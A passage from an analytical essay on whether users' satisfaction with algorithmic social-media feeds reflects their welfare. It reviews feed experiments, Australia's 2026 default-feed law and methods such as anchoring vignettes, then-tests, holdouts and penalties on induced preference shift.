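Eslami and colleagues conclude that learning about the algorithm increased satisfaction over time, but their evidence is thin. They had no comparison group and didn't measure satisfaction at the start, so they relied on participants' own view of whether the study had changed it. The figure of 24 also combines people who were more satisfied with people who noticed no change.

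Participants were also no longer judging the same feed. By the follow-up, 21 of the 30 had started trying to influence what they saw on Facebook. Some sorted posts by time, while others visited the pages of neglected friends or became choosier about what they liked. Their satisfaction may have held up partly because they had fixed what they disliked. The study gives some support to the view that satisfied users are well served, since most participants found few hidden posts that they wanted. But their satisfaction was weaker evidence about the losses that mattered most to them, such as posts by close friends and family, because they hadn't known about those losses until someone pointed them out.

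### Living with another feed

An afternoon with FeedVis can't show how people would feel after months with a different feed. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a much longer trial around the 2020 US presidential election, with more than 20,000 consenting users on Facebook and more than 20,000 on Instagram. The researchers gave a random group on each platform a chronological feed for three months and left the rest with the usual ranking.

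Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Their political attitudes and knowledge did not change significantly.

The fall in time spent supports Mosseri's claim about engagement but doesn't settle his claim about satisfaction. Users may have spent less time because they were bored and missed the old feed, or because they had seen what their friends had posted and were happy to stop there. The main results concern time, content and politics, and don't include users' own verdict on the feed.

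Bocconi University points out that the finding on attitudes, which seemed to suggest that the ranking had little political influence, did not show what happens when a platform switches an algorithm on. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching it both on and off in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, a study with 4,965 participants. For seven weeks in 2023, they randomly assigned active American users of X to the algorithmic "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed. Because some participants had previously used one feed and some the other, the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and off separately.

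Switching on X's algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved users' opinions to the right. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* reports that users who switched from the chronological feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues important to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Nature Asia (2026) reports that switching the algorithm off had little effect on users' views or on which accounts they followed. Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost (2026) that this asymmetry was the team's most striking finding and that nobody had documented it before.

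Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry partly to the accounts that users follow. The algorithm showed more posts by conservative activists, and some users responded by following those activists. They kept following them after the algorithm was switched off, so the activists' posts still appeared in their chronological feeds, which show posts from followed accounts. Switching off the algorithm therefore didn't give these users the feed they would have had if they had never used it.

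The same thing could happen to the newspaper reader. Suppose she once followed 99 people who each posted once a day, and the local paper, which posted three times. In chronological order, about one post in 34 came from the paper. Over a year of watching clips in the ranked feed, she also starts following 40 clip-makers who each post five times a day. If she then switches to a chronological feed, about one post in 100 comes from the paper. She might reasonably decide that the alternative offers little local news, though this is partly because the ranked feed led her to follow the clip-makers.

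X's algorithm also demoted posts by news organisations, according to PsyPost. A user who still follows her local paper may therefore see more of its reports if she switches to the chronological feed, even if they make up a smaller share of her feed than they once did.

An opinion that survives a return to the old conditions looks learned, by Elster's contrast between learning and habit. But the conditions didn't fully return, so the asymmetry can't show whether these users had learned something or were still under the same influence. The researchers also didn't switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people. They compared users who had been on the chronological feed before the experiment with users who had been on the algorithmic one, and the two groups may have differed. The asymmetry is also in political opinions rather than opinions of the feed, so a user whose politics stayed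 the same could still have come to prefer chronological order.

The X experiment changes what one can infer from the earlier result on Facebook and Instagram. An algorithm may have changed users' opinions even if those opinions stay the same after it is switched off. Likewise, a feed may have shaped users' tastes even if those tastes stay the same when users get a different feed.

The most drastic alternative to a feed is having no feed. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a random group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day for the average participant. Compared with a control group who kept their accounts, these users reported slightly higher well-being, knew less about the news and were less politically polarised.

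After four weeks without Facebook, participants used it less than the control group did and asked for less money to give it up again. Of the large experiments, this one comes closest to recording a changed verdict, because people valued the service less after living without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured Facebook's value in a similar way, but asked people who were still using it. Their figures might have been lower if users had first spent a month away.

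People who spent a month without Facebook may have learned that they could manage well without it, or they may only have lost the habit and would value it as highly as before once they picked it up again. The lower price they put on Facebook after the month therefore doesn't prove that their earlier price was mistaken. The experiment also compared having Facebook with not having it, so it can't show whether participants would have preferred a different feed.

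The results on well-being and knowledge matter to the view that contentment with too little proves nothing. The same group came to feel a little better and to know less about the news. A satisfaction survey would have detected only the improvement in how they felt, even if nobody's preferences had adapted. Someone who equates welfare with pleasure could call the month a success, but someone who thinks citizens need a minimum of news would want to know how much these users still knew.

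### Why going back proves little

Suppose the newspaper reader tries a chronological feed for a month and then returns to her clips. The clips may suit her better. But she may also have gone back because a month was too short, because the alternative was badly made, or because her tastes had adapted too deeply for any ordinary trial to change them. Each explanation predicts something different about other users or other trials:

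| Why she goes back | What would support this explanation |
|---|---|
| The old feed suits her better | Users who start with a good alternative also come to prefer the old feed |
| The trial was too short | Fewer users go back after six months than after one |
| The alternative was badly made | Fewer users go back when they get a better alternative |
| Her tastes have adapted deeply | She goes back even after a long trial of a good alternative, but new users prefer the alternative |

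The existing trials are short for this purpose. If users need three to six months to adapt to a change in recommendations, as Stray and colleagues suggest, then the seven-week trial on X was too short, and the three-month trials on Facebook and Instagram were barely long enough. A user who has watched clips for years might need even longer.

Chronological order is also a weak alternative. It favours whoever posts most, and in the 2020 experiment it showed users more posts from untrustworthy sources. A user who rejects it may be rejecting those posts, and might have welcomed a ranked feed that kept her local paper near the top. Researchers and legislators have concentrated on chronological and following-only feeds because they are easy to define, but critics of narrowed feeds need not think these are the best replacement.

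Deep adaptation is the hardest explanation to test, because a critic can always say that the user needed more time with the alternative feed. New users offer a partial check, since they have no old feed to be attached to. If they also come to prefer the clips after trying both feeds for a long time, her return to the clips looks much less like a symptom of adaptation.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a return is worth as evidence. Suppose that half of users have an old feed that is better for them than the alternative and half have one that is worse. After a trial, 90 per cent of the first half go back. So do 60 per cent of the second half, because the trial was short or their tastes have adapted. The chance that the old feed was better for a user who goes back is

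P(old feed better | goes back) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60

The chance rises from 50 to 60 per cent if she returns, and falls to 20 per cent if she stays with the alternative. With these numbers, a changed verdict is much stronger evidence than an unchanged one, but it is not proof, since some users will stay with a new feed for a while only because it is new.

### A choice of default in Australia

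Nearly everyone in Australia who uses a large social platform will soon be asked to make this choice. On 25 November 2026, Parliament passed the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill, which requires online services to protect users from foreseeable harm. Under the part of the bill that the government calls "My Feed, My Way", platforms must notify new and existing users and ask them to choose a default feed. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My Feed, My Way* (2026), users over 16 can keep personalised recommendations or see only the friends and creators they follow, and platforms must respect their choice each time they open the app.

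The law leaves the communications minister, Anika Wells, to decide which services must offer the choice and how the controls will work, and her department is consulting on the rules (GeekRadar, *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands*, 2026). The maximum penalty for breaching the wider duty of care is A$109.2 million or 5 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

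The start date depends on royal assent, the formal step that turns a bill into law. The September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* would have started the duty of care 12 months after assent. The minister announced a 12-month transition after the vote, so platforms will probably have to comply from around the end of 2027.

The requirement may fall short of the option to turn off algorithms that Jacqueline So's *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (2026) describes. GeekRadar points out that the following-only feed determines which accounts supply the posts, but not how the platform orders them. A platform might still rank posts from followed accounts by predicted engagement. The newspaper reader could then choose the following-only feed and find her council reports as far down as before.

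The prompt removes one explanation for why few Europeans have adopted feeds without profiling. Nobody will have to search for the setting, and a user who picks the following-only feed won't have to pick it again the next day. If few Australians still choose it, platforms will have a stronger argument than they do now that people prefer recommendations.

Users' responses to such a prompt would be far from conclusive. The prompt offers users a choice but doesn't show them what their feed has been leaving out, which FeedVis did. A user who never noticed that local reports had disappeared won't learn about them from the prompt. Existing users will also judge the options by the feed they are used to, and the ranking helped to build their lists of followed accounts. New users won't have that history, but they won't be following anyone either, so a following-only feed will look empty on the first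 day.

Since users will choose their own feed, any later difference in satisfaction between the two groups could reflect the kind of people who chose each one. It would be more informative to learn how many people switch after six months, and in which direction.

It is uncertain whether anyone outside the companies will learn how many users choose each feed or how satisfied they are afterwards. The government's September announcement includes no plan to publish these figures. The law firm Mallesons (2026) notes that the draft law added new duties to report on transparency. In its November 2026 report on the bill, the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee also discusses giving researchers access to data and the use of "sock puppet identities", presumably accounts researchers set up to see what a platform shows them. Either the reporting or the research could produce useful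 figures if the final rules cover the choice of feed.

Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, suggests that Australia may serve as a trial for other countries. Meta and other platforms have repeatedly said that users claim to prefer feeds without algorithms but engage less once they have them. Hutchinson asks whether less engagement would be bad, a question that counting minutes or clicks in Australia won't answer.

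Teach Us Consent, the group whose "Fix Our Feeds" campaign preceded the Australian scheme, is campaigning for a similar law in Britain that would let users opt in to recommendation algorithms. Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026) reports that the campaign's supporters include former prime ministers of Australia and New Zealand and the charities Plan International UK and Movember, which focuses on men's health. When asked about the campaign, a government spokesperson pointed to Britain's planned ban on social media for under-16s, which would not change adults' feeds.

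The group commissioned a survey of 1,966 British adults, in which 90 per cent said they were worried about algorithms recommending content that harms children's mental health. This is evidence of public concern, but it shows little about whether people are satisfied with their own feeds, since a woman can enjoy the clips she watches and still worry about what the same app shows her nephew.

The campaign in Australia originally demanded that following-only feeds be the default, with recommendations for those who opted in. Rintoul reports in *Social media laws* that the government chose a pop-up box instead, though Teach Us Consent considers the result consistent with its aims. The difference matters for testing adaptation because, if platforms moved everyone to a following-only feed, even people who had never thought of trying one would spend some time with it before deciding whether to go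 back. Under the pop-up, a user can reject the alternative without having seen it. But a following-only default would impose a change on people who were happy with what they had, and some would stay with a worse feed out of inertia.

### Naming what is missing

Instagram's "Your Algorithm" feature shows users a list of topics and lets them indicate what they want more or less of. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*, Instagram first tested the feature on Reels in October 2025, extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and brought it to the main feed in June. This gives users more control than a choice between two defaults, because they can keep the ranking and correct it.

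How much the topic list helps a reader depends on what she already knows she wants. Instagram fills in the initial list from the user's activity in the app, so after a year of clips, the newspaper reader's list might well contain comedy, cooking and dogs, but not the council. If she has only lowered her expectations, she can add local news in a few seconds, since she has wanted it all along. A reader with sour grapes will see no reason to add it. The neighbour could read the whole list, find that it matches her tastes perfectly, and close it without learning that a feed could have shown her news about her street.

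## Ways of measuring that allow for adaptation

A satisfaction rating, like a list of topics, won't show what the neighbour doesn't know she is missing. Health researchers have a similar problem. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes Sen's example of two Indian states. People in Kerala live longest but report the most illness. People in Bihar report the least, although medical care there is poor and lives are short, so a ranking based on self-reported health would put Bihar first.

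Sen could see the mistake because he also had figures on how long people lived. Researchers have tried to correct self-reports and to find other evidence to compare with them, and a platform could do either.

### Rating other people's feeds

King and colleagues' fix is the anchoring vignette, a short description of an imaginary person whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. To measure how much say people have in government, they described five people who lack clean drinking water. One, Alison, supports an opposition candidate who has promised to address the problem and will probably win. Another, Moses, can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence. Since everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in how people rate Moses should reflect differences in their standards.

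The simplest correction replaces a respondent's rating of herself with its position among her ratings of the vignettes. If she gives herself y and gives two vignettes z₁ and z₂, from worse to better, her corrected score C is

C = 1 if y < z₁; 2 if y = z₁; 3 if z₁ < y < z₂; 4 if y = z₂; 5 if y > z₂.

In a 2002 survey of 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico, the raw answers implied that the Chinese had more say in government than the Mexicans, who had recently voted out their ruling party. Respondents also rated the say of fictional people, and correcting their answers for these ratings reversed the order. Forty per cent of the Chinese respondents gave themselves less say than they gave Moses, a fictional man who could not vote and felt that no one in government cared about his problem.

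A platform could describe Anna, whose feed has only clips, and Ben, whose feed has clips and regular reports on his town. With the ratings invented earlier for the newspaper reader, the correction gives:

| | Her own feed | Anna's feed | Ben's feed | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Second year | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

Her rating hasn't changed, but her corrected score shows that her feed used to match Ben's and now matches Anna's. Vignettes can therefore reveal lowered expectations, provided that she judges her own feed by the same standard as a stranger's. If she has lowered her standard only for her own feed, she will still give Anna 3 and Ben 4, and the correction won't detect the change.

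Respondents must also understand each description in the same way. Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues (2015), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research*, tested both conditions on health vignettes that 52,388 people in ten countries had rated. Respondents mostly judged themselves and the characters by the same standard, but people in different countries and social groups seemed to read the same description as showing different levels of health. For example, a yearly visit to the doctor might suggest a sensible check-up in a rich country and an illness in a poor one. "Regular local reports" could suggest careful journalism to one user and crime gossip to another, so a good vignette would state what Ben found out and when.

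Differences in how people use rating scales may also need little correction. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) finds that people differ only a little in how they space the steps of a scale, and that those differences have little to do with who they are. But a user who spaces the steps evenly can still lower her standards over a year.

The correction fails in cases of sour grapes. A reader who has decided that local news is trivial may rate Ben's feed below Anna's, and King and colleagues treat such reversals as ties, which hides the change of mind. The correction works only partly when readers are unaware of what they are missing. The neighbour learns from the description of Ben's feed that a feed can carry local reports, but the descriptions can't help with anything the researchers didn't think to include. A reader who never noticed her local reports disappear may also believe that her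 feed is still like Ben's.

### Rating the past by present standards

Researchers who study patients' quality of life use memory instead. Patients rate their health before treatment and again afterwards. At the second sitting, they also take a "then-test", in which they rate their earlier health once more by the standards they have now. Sébille, Lix and colleagues (2021), in *Critical examination of current response shift methods*, give the arithmetic:

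apparent change = after − before

corrected change = after − then-test

change in standards = before − then-test

Chemotherapy patients may get used to fatigue and later rate their fatigue before treatment lower than they did at the time. Suppose the newspaper reader gave her feed a 4 last year and gives it a 4 today. If she now thinks last year's feed deserved a 5, the apparent change is 0, but the corrected change, from 5 to 4, is −1.

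Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, reviewed 150 studies that used the then-test or other methods to look for changes in patients' standards or priorities. Most studies found at least one change, but only 16 per cent of the 4,868 effects they tested showed one. The typical change in standards was between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations. If feed ratings have a standard deviation of one star, that is about a quarter of a star. This is much less than in the reader's case and might be too little to hide a serious loss of quality.

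The then-test's best-known weakness is recall. According to *Relationships Between Self-Rated Health at Three Time Points*, people tend to overrate their past health. A user who did the same for her old feed would report a decline that never happened. Researchers can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, because the error doesn't always run in the same direction. In *Conventional and retrospective change in health-related quality of life of trauma patients*, patients on average remembered their earlier health as slightly worse than they had rated it at the time. The errors in recall also agreed closely with the supposed changes in standards, so the two are hard to tell apart.

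Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, asked 24 cancer patients to think aloud as they rated their quality of life. The then-test assumes that patients use the same standard for the past and the present because they rate both in one sitting. But their standards of comparison differed in 83 cases between the past and present ratings, and in 70 between the ratings made before and after treatment. One woman rated her present quality of life 3, comparing it with life before cancer. She then rated the earlier period 7, because it was so much better than the present.

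Patients also often thought of the wrong time. They referred to the same period as in the first interview and described it in the same way in only 60 of 162 answers. Taminiau-Bloem and colleagues conclude that the then-test may replace one set of biases with another. Still, some patients do knowingly revise their standards. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of interview studies, describes a study in which 14 of 65 patients showed signs of doing so when they explained their answers.

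*Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* reports an attempt to correct for recall errors in older hospital patients' then-test scores, which are their later ratings of how they were earlier. A platform could more simply keep a record of what it showed and ask readers to rate a sample of last year's feed alongside this week's, though the old news would be out of date.

Even with perfect records, the then-test corrects only for lowered expectations. A reader with sour grapes would give her old feed a 3 because she now has contempt for local news, and the platform would record an improvement. The test can't be used on the neighbour, who has no earlier feed to rate.

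Asking people about their priorities is more likely to detect sour grapes. In one method that Sébille and colleagues describe, patients name the five areas of life that matter most to them and divide 100 points among them. If the reader gave local news 30 points last year and 5 soon after the reports vanished, the drop would be a reason to suspect sour grapes. But she might give the same answers if she had learned to enjoy clips, and the neighbour wouldn't list local news at all.

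### Living with both feeds

Users could also try both feeds for a long time and then choose one to keep. A platform might give half the participants six months of clips followed by six months of a mixed feed with local reports, and give the other half the same feeds in reverse order. People may prefer whatever they are used to, so the result is clear only if most people in both groups choose the same feed. Suppose the mixed feed is chosen by 60 per cent of those who finished on clips and 75 per cent of those who finished on the mixed feed. Habit explains the gap between the groups, but most people in each group still chose the mixed feed.

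This trial deals with all three kinds of adaptation better than a survey does. A reader with lowered expectations can compare the feeds directly. One with sour grapes gets the reports back and has time to reconsider them. The neighbour finds out that a feed can carry such reports. But the trial can't reveal a wish for something neither feed contains. Six months may also be too short, and users still follow the accounts the old feed led them to follow.

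In a long holdout, the platform keeps some users on the old feed and gives everyone else the new one, assigning them at random instead of letting them choose. It then regularly asks both groups how satisfied they are. If users of the new feed become less satisfied than the others and the gap later closes, that suggests their expectations have fallen. If no gap ever opens, the new feed may have done no harm, or its users may not know what they have lost. To find out which, the platform could ask both groups whether they heard about the school closure before the council voted, and how much they care about local news. Because the feeds were assigned at random, a clear difference in the answers would be an effect of the feeds, though it could be learning as easily as sour grapes.

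Holdouts can also mislead. If publishers write for the feed that most people have, the small group on the old feed gets posts designed for the new one. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) points out that withholding recommendations from many people also raises ethical and commercial concerns. But Facebook and Pandora have kept holdouts for years, and a platform that already has one could add these questions with little extra work.

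### Measuring what a user can reach

A researcher can also measure the options a user has instead of asking her opinion. The simplest way is to count, for example, how many of the 100 reports that the local paper published last month appeared in her feed, and how many she could have found by searching or changing her settings. The count stays the same however far her standards have fallen.

Barrier-to-Exit is a more ambitious measure of this kind. Bogdana Rakova and Rumman Chowdhury introduced it in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (2019) to estimate how much effort a user must make before a recommender recognises that her tastes have changed. For each category, such as thrillers, it starts with the strength of the interest she has shown in a given period:

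c = sum of (how well each item fits the category × her rating of it)

A reader's normal range runs from two standard deviations below her recent average to two above it. When her interest falls from above this range to below it, the barrier is the sum of her interest values in the periods between. For example, if her interest in clips is 6, 5 and 4 in three successive periods before it drops below the range, her barrier is 15. If there were only one period in between, at 5, her barrier would be 5.

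Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse*, applied the measure to about 51 million ratings of books on Amazon from 1998 to 2018. The barrier rose by about 1.8 per cent a year, or 43 per cent over the whole period. This could mean that Amazon's recommender had made it harder for people to change their tastes, but Rystrøm doesn't regard it as proof. The recommender probably learns much more from purchases and browsing than from ratings. The formula also leaves out what Amazon recommended, so the barrier would also rise if readers had started to change their tastes more gradually for reasons of their own.

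A worse fault for studying adaptation is that the measure can be calculated only for users whose ratings show a change of taste, about 50,000 of roughly 15 million. Someone who has settled into a feed of clips never tries to leave, so there is no barrier to measure in her case. The measure therefore omits the users whose contentment is in question.

Rystrøm suggests that researchers use fake accounts instead. An account could watch only clips for a month and then start searching for council news, while the researchers count the days until local reports appear in its feed. This tests the system directly and doesn't depend on whether real users want to change.

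All these measures would show that the neighbour's feed has no local reports, whether or not she knows it. But they can't show that she has adapted or that she is worse off, because a chess player with an excellent feed of nothing but chess would get the same result.

### Comparing a post with the next-best thing

Uğurel and Yabe want recommenders to ask whether a suggestion will leave the user better off than her alternatives. They developed the idea for trips to places such as restaurants and museums, where a person who follows bad advice can't get the journey back. They define the net value of an outing as its benefit minus the cost of travel, and propose two tests:

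- Recommend an outing only if the chance that its net value is at least zero is high enough.
- Recommend it only if its expected regret is low enough, where regret is the net value of the best alternative minus that of the outing.

If no option passes, the system recommends nothing. On a feed, what readers mainly give up is time. Suppose a clip would give a reader 3 units of benefit but take time worth 1 unit to her, while a council report would have a net value of 2.5. The clip passes the first test because its net value is 2. But its regret is 0.5, so a system that allows at most 0.3 would not recommend it.

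Uğurel and Yabe tried both tests on 250 simulated travellers over 60 days. A standard recommender left 39.7 per cent of them worse off than their own choice would have. The regret test cut this to 31.3 per cent and raised the average net value of a trip from 0.089 to 0.242. A recommender with perfect knowledge of their preferences reached 0.377.

The researchers wrote the travellers' preferences themselves, so the simulation could measure benefit exactly. A real system would have to estimate it, and Uğurel and Yabe's does so from the satisfaction people report after each trip. Lowered expectations do little harm here if they raise satisfaction with clips and reports equally. But if the reader has sour grapes about council reports, the system will estimate that they are worth little to her, and the clip will pass the test.

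The choice of alternatives matters even more. In theory the regret test covers everything the person could do, but in practice the system would compare only the options it was already about to suggest. If a rough model has removed every council report from the candidates, no report can be the next-best option. The neighbour's clips would then pass the test because they are better than other clips.

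### Keeping tastes close to a baseline

An earlier proposal was to limit how far a feed may change its users. A team at Berkeley and MIT outlined it in *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) and developed it a year later. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, first train a model on records of what people saw and chose, and use it to predict how their tastes would develop under a new ranking. They then compare those tastes with a baseline they consider safe:

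D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

Here xₜ is the item the user picks at time t, uₜ is her taste under the new ranking, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is her taste under the baseline. Each product is the value of the item to someone with that taste. If each of the reader's clips is worth 0.9 under the taste her feed has given her and 0.4 under her old taste, each clip adds 0.5 to D. Training the system to keep D small penalizes changes in taste that make people easier to please.

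Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users with two baselines, the tastes that users started with and those they would develop from a random feed. They compared a system trained only to maximise engagement over the long run with one that also had to do well by the two baselines:

| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Engagement only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The tastes users ended up with | 7.49 | 5.28 |
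| The tastes they started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The tastes a random feed would have given them | −1.09 | 4.57 |

A company that asked users only about their current tastes would have picked the first system, even though its recommendations had no value by users' original tastes. The penalty lowered the score based on current tastes by about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting that rewards manipulation, and that real people's tastes are more complicated.

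The hardest choice is the baseline. A system that used the reader's original tastes would resist even changes she welcomes, and would do nothing for the neighbour, who never had a taste for local news. Using a random feed as the baseline might introduce the neighbour to local reports, but such a feed mostly reflects whatever the platform has most of, so if nine posts in ten are clips, a taste for clips will count as natural.

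Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object to the random baseline and to two alternatives: serving people according to the tastes they would have had without the system, and stopping the system from using changes in taste as a means to its goals. None of these methods accounts for whether the user wants to change. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so a feed that changed his taste would benefit him. Ashton and Franklin would therefore ask people which changes they welcome, though they admit that a system might learn to influence those answers too.

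In later work, *Constructive Alignment* keeps the idea of a baseline, while *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which Carroll co-wrote, replaces preferences with standards for a system's role.

A penalty on shifts works well for sour grapes, because the reader's old liking for council reports still counts after she has talked herself out of it. It also protects a reader whose interest faded after the reports disappeared without her noticing. But it misses lowered expectations. A reader who expects less still ranks feeds the same way, so a model trained on her choices would show no shift to penalise.

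### What each view would accept

Suppose a platform used all these methods and found that, after long trials in both orders, most users chose clips, including the newspaper reader. But suppose people with the clips feed were half as likely to hear about a council consultation before it closed.

Someone who trusts satisfied users would say that the clips feed is better for her, since she chose it with full experience of both. A follower of Nussbaum would reply that she still lacks something she ought to have. Colburn would ask whether she would still like clips if she learned how she came to like them. Dorsey would ask only how bad it is for her to miss the consultation, and would ask the same if she had always loved clips. They disagree about what makes something good for her, not about what she wants, so a larger survey wouldn't settle the question.

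| Method | A satisfied user is the best evidence | Contentment with too little proves nothing | The fault lies in how the preference formed | Adaptation is beside the point | What data can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring vignettes | Accepts the corrected rating | Accepts it if the vignettes describe what people can know or do | Gives it little weight, since only standards have changed | Accepts ratings of how well a feed does a stated job | What a feed is for |
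| Then-test | Accepts it if users rate saved posts, not memories | Takes a fall as a warning, but no fall proves nothing | Distrusts it if tastes have changed too | Uses it to check whether ratings are reliable | Whether old or new standards are the right ones |
| Choice after a long trial | Treats it as the strongest evidence | Accepts it if both feeds give users enough | Accepts it if users knew both feeds and were free to choose | Accepts it as evidence of what suits the user | Whether an informed choice can be bad for the chooser |
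| Long holdout | Looks at satisfaction and later choices | Looks at what users know and can do | Looks at whether tastes differ, and why | Looks for a specific harm or benefit | Which differences count as losses |
| Option-set measures | Cares only if users would want what is missing | Accepts them as direct evidence | Uses them to check whether the user had alternatives | Cares only if what is missing is valuable | How much a feed owes its user |
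| Next-best alternative | Accepts it if users judge the value | Accepts it if value includes being informed | Accepts it if the tastes behind the estimates are sound | Accepts it if the estimates track real value | What makes one post better for someone than another |
| Penalty on shifts in taste | Objects if users welcome the change | Gives it little weight, since a stable taste may be for too little | Accepts it if the baseline is fair | Sees no harm in a shift as such | Which influences on taste are legitimate |
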